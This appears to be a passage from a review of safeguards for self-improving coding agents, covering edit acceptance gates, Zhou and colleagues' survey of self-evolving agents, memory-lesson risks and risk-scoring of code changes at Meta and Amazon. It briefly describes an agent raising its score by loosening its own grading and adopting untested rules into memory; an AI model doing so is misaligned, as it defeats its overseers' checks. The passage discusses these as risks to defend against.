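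The edit then goes through automatic code checks, regression tests, small trial runs and tasks kept out of development. The system compares it with a frozen copy of the previous version, using the same seeds and budget, which removes some of the luck from the comparison. It keeps the edit only if

- performance improves on the tasks kept out of development
- nothing gets worse on a set of protected tests
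- the evidence can be traced to its source
- the edit works with the other components
- the previous version can be restored

A change to the evaluator has to pass a separate set of tests, so the agent can't raise its score by loosening the grading. Whether an edit is kept doesn't depend on the written prediction of how it might fail, but that prediction could help decide which regression tests to add.

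Gao and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They show improvements in parts of the system but don't report how many harmful edits this gate would stop compared with a simpler one.

### Changes that take effect before a test

A gate at the end of each round can't catch a change that the agent makes and uses within the round. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update themselves at different times. One of them, Live-SWE-agent, writes new tools for itself while it is still repairing software. Others store lessons from one repair and retrieve them during the next.

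Zhou and colleagues point out that a change adopted early can use fresh feedback but may rest on incomplete evidence. Waiting allows wider testing but delays the benefit. An agent may also learn the wrong lesson from a successful repair. If it fixes one crash by reinstalling a package and then records "reinstall packages after a crash", the passing tests show that the repair worked, but they don't show that the rule will help next time. An agent that adds the rule to its memory without testing it further is relying on its own prediction that the rule will help.

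This matters more when the team can't easily undo the change. A developer can read and delete a bad memory entry. A change to the agent's control code affects more of its decisions, and a change to the model's weights is harder still to trace or reverse. Mistakes in deeper changes tend to cause larger losses, so under the cost rule a team can justify less testing for a memory entry than for a new set of weights. According to the survey, commercial products mostly keep to changes that people can inspect and edit.

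Zhou and colleagues recommend testing whether an update improved an agent by comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy on new tasks under the same conditions, and reporting regressions and costs along with gains. They also warn against using related tasks to create updates, select them and report the final performance. Self-Harness partly avoids this by hiding some tasks from the model that proposes edits. But the hidden tasks are used both to help select the edits and to calculate the final scores, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. A third set of tasks, used only for the final scores, would give a fairer estimate.

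### Risk scores in ordinary software

Software companies use risk scores, which predict harm from a code change, either to add a check, by holding back a change they would otherwise release, or to remove a check.

The 2024 study by Abreu and colleagues at Meta is an example of adding a check. The changes that caused serious incidents at Meta had all reached users despite the company's existing checks, so even a fallible prediction could add protection. When a score can only hold changes back, a mistake delays a good change or fails to stop a bad one, but it never lets a change skip a test.

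Meta's later system, RADAR, keeps automatic validation but removes human review, so its mistakes can let through changes that a person might have stopped. The model for Amazon's Prime Video would relax a complete block on changes, so its errors would allow incidents that the block would have prevented.
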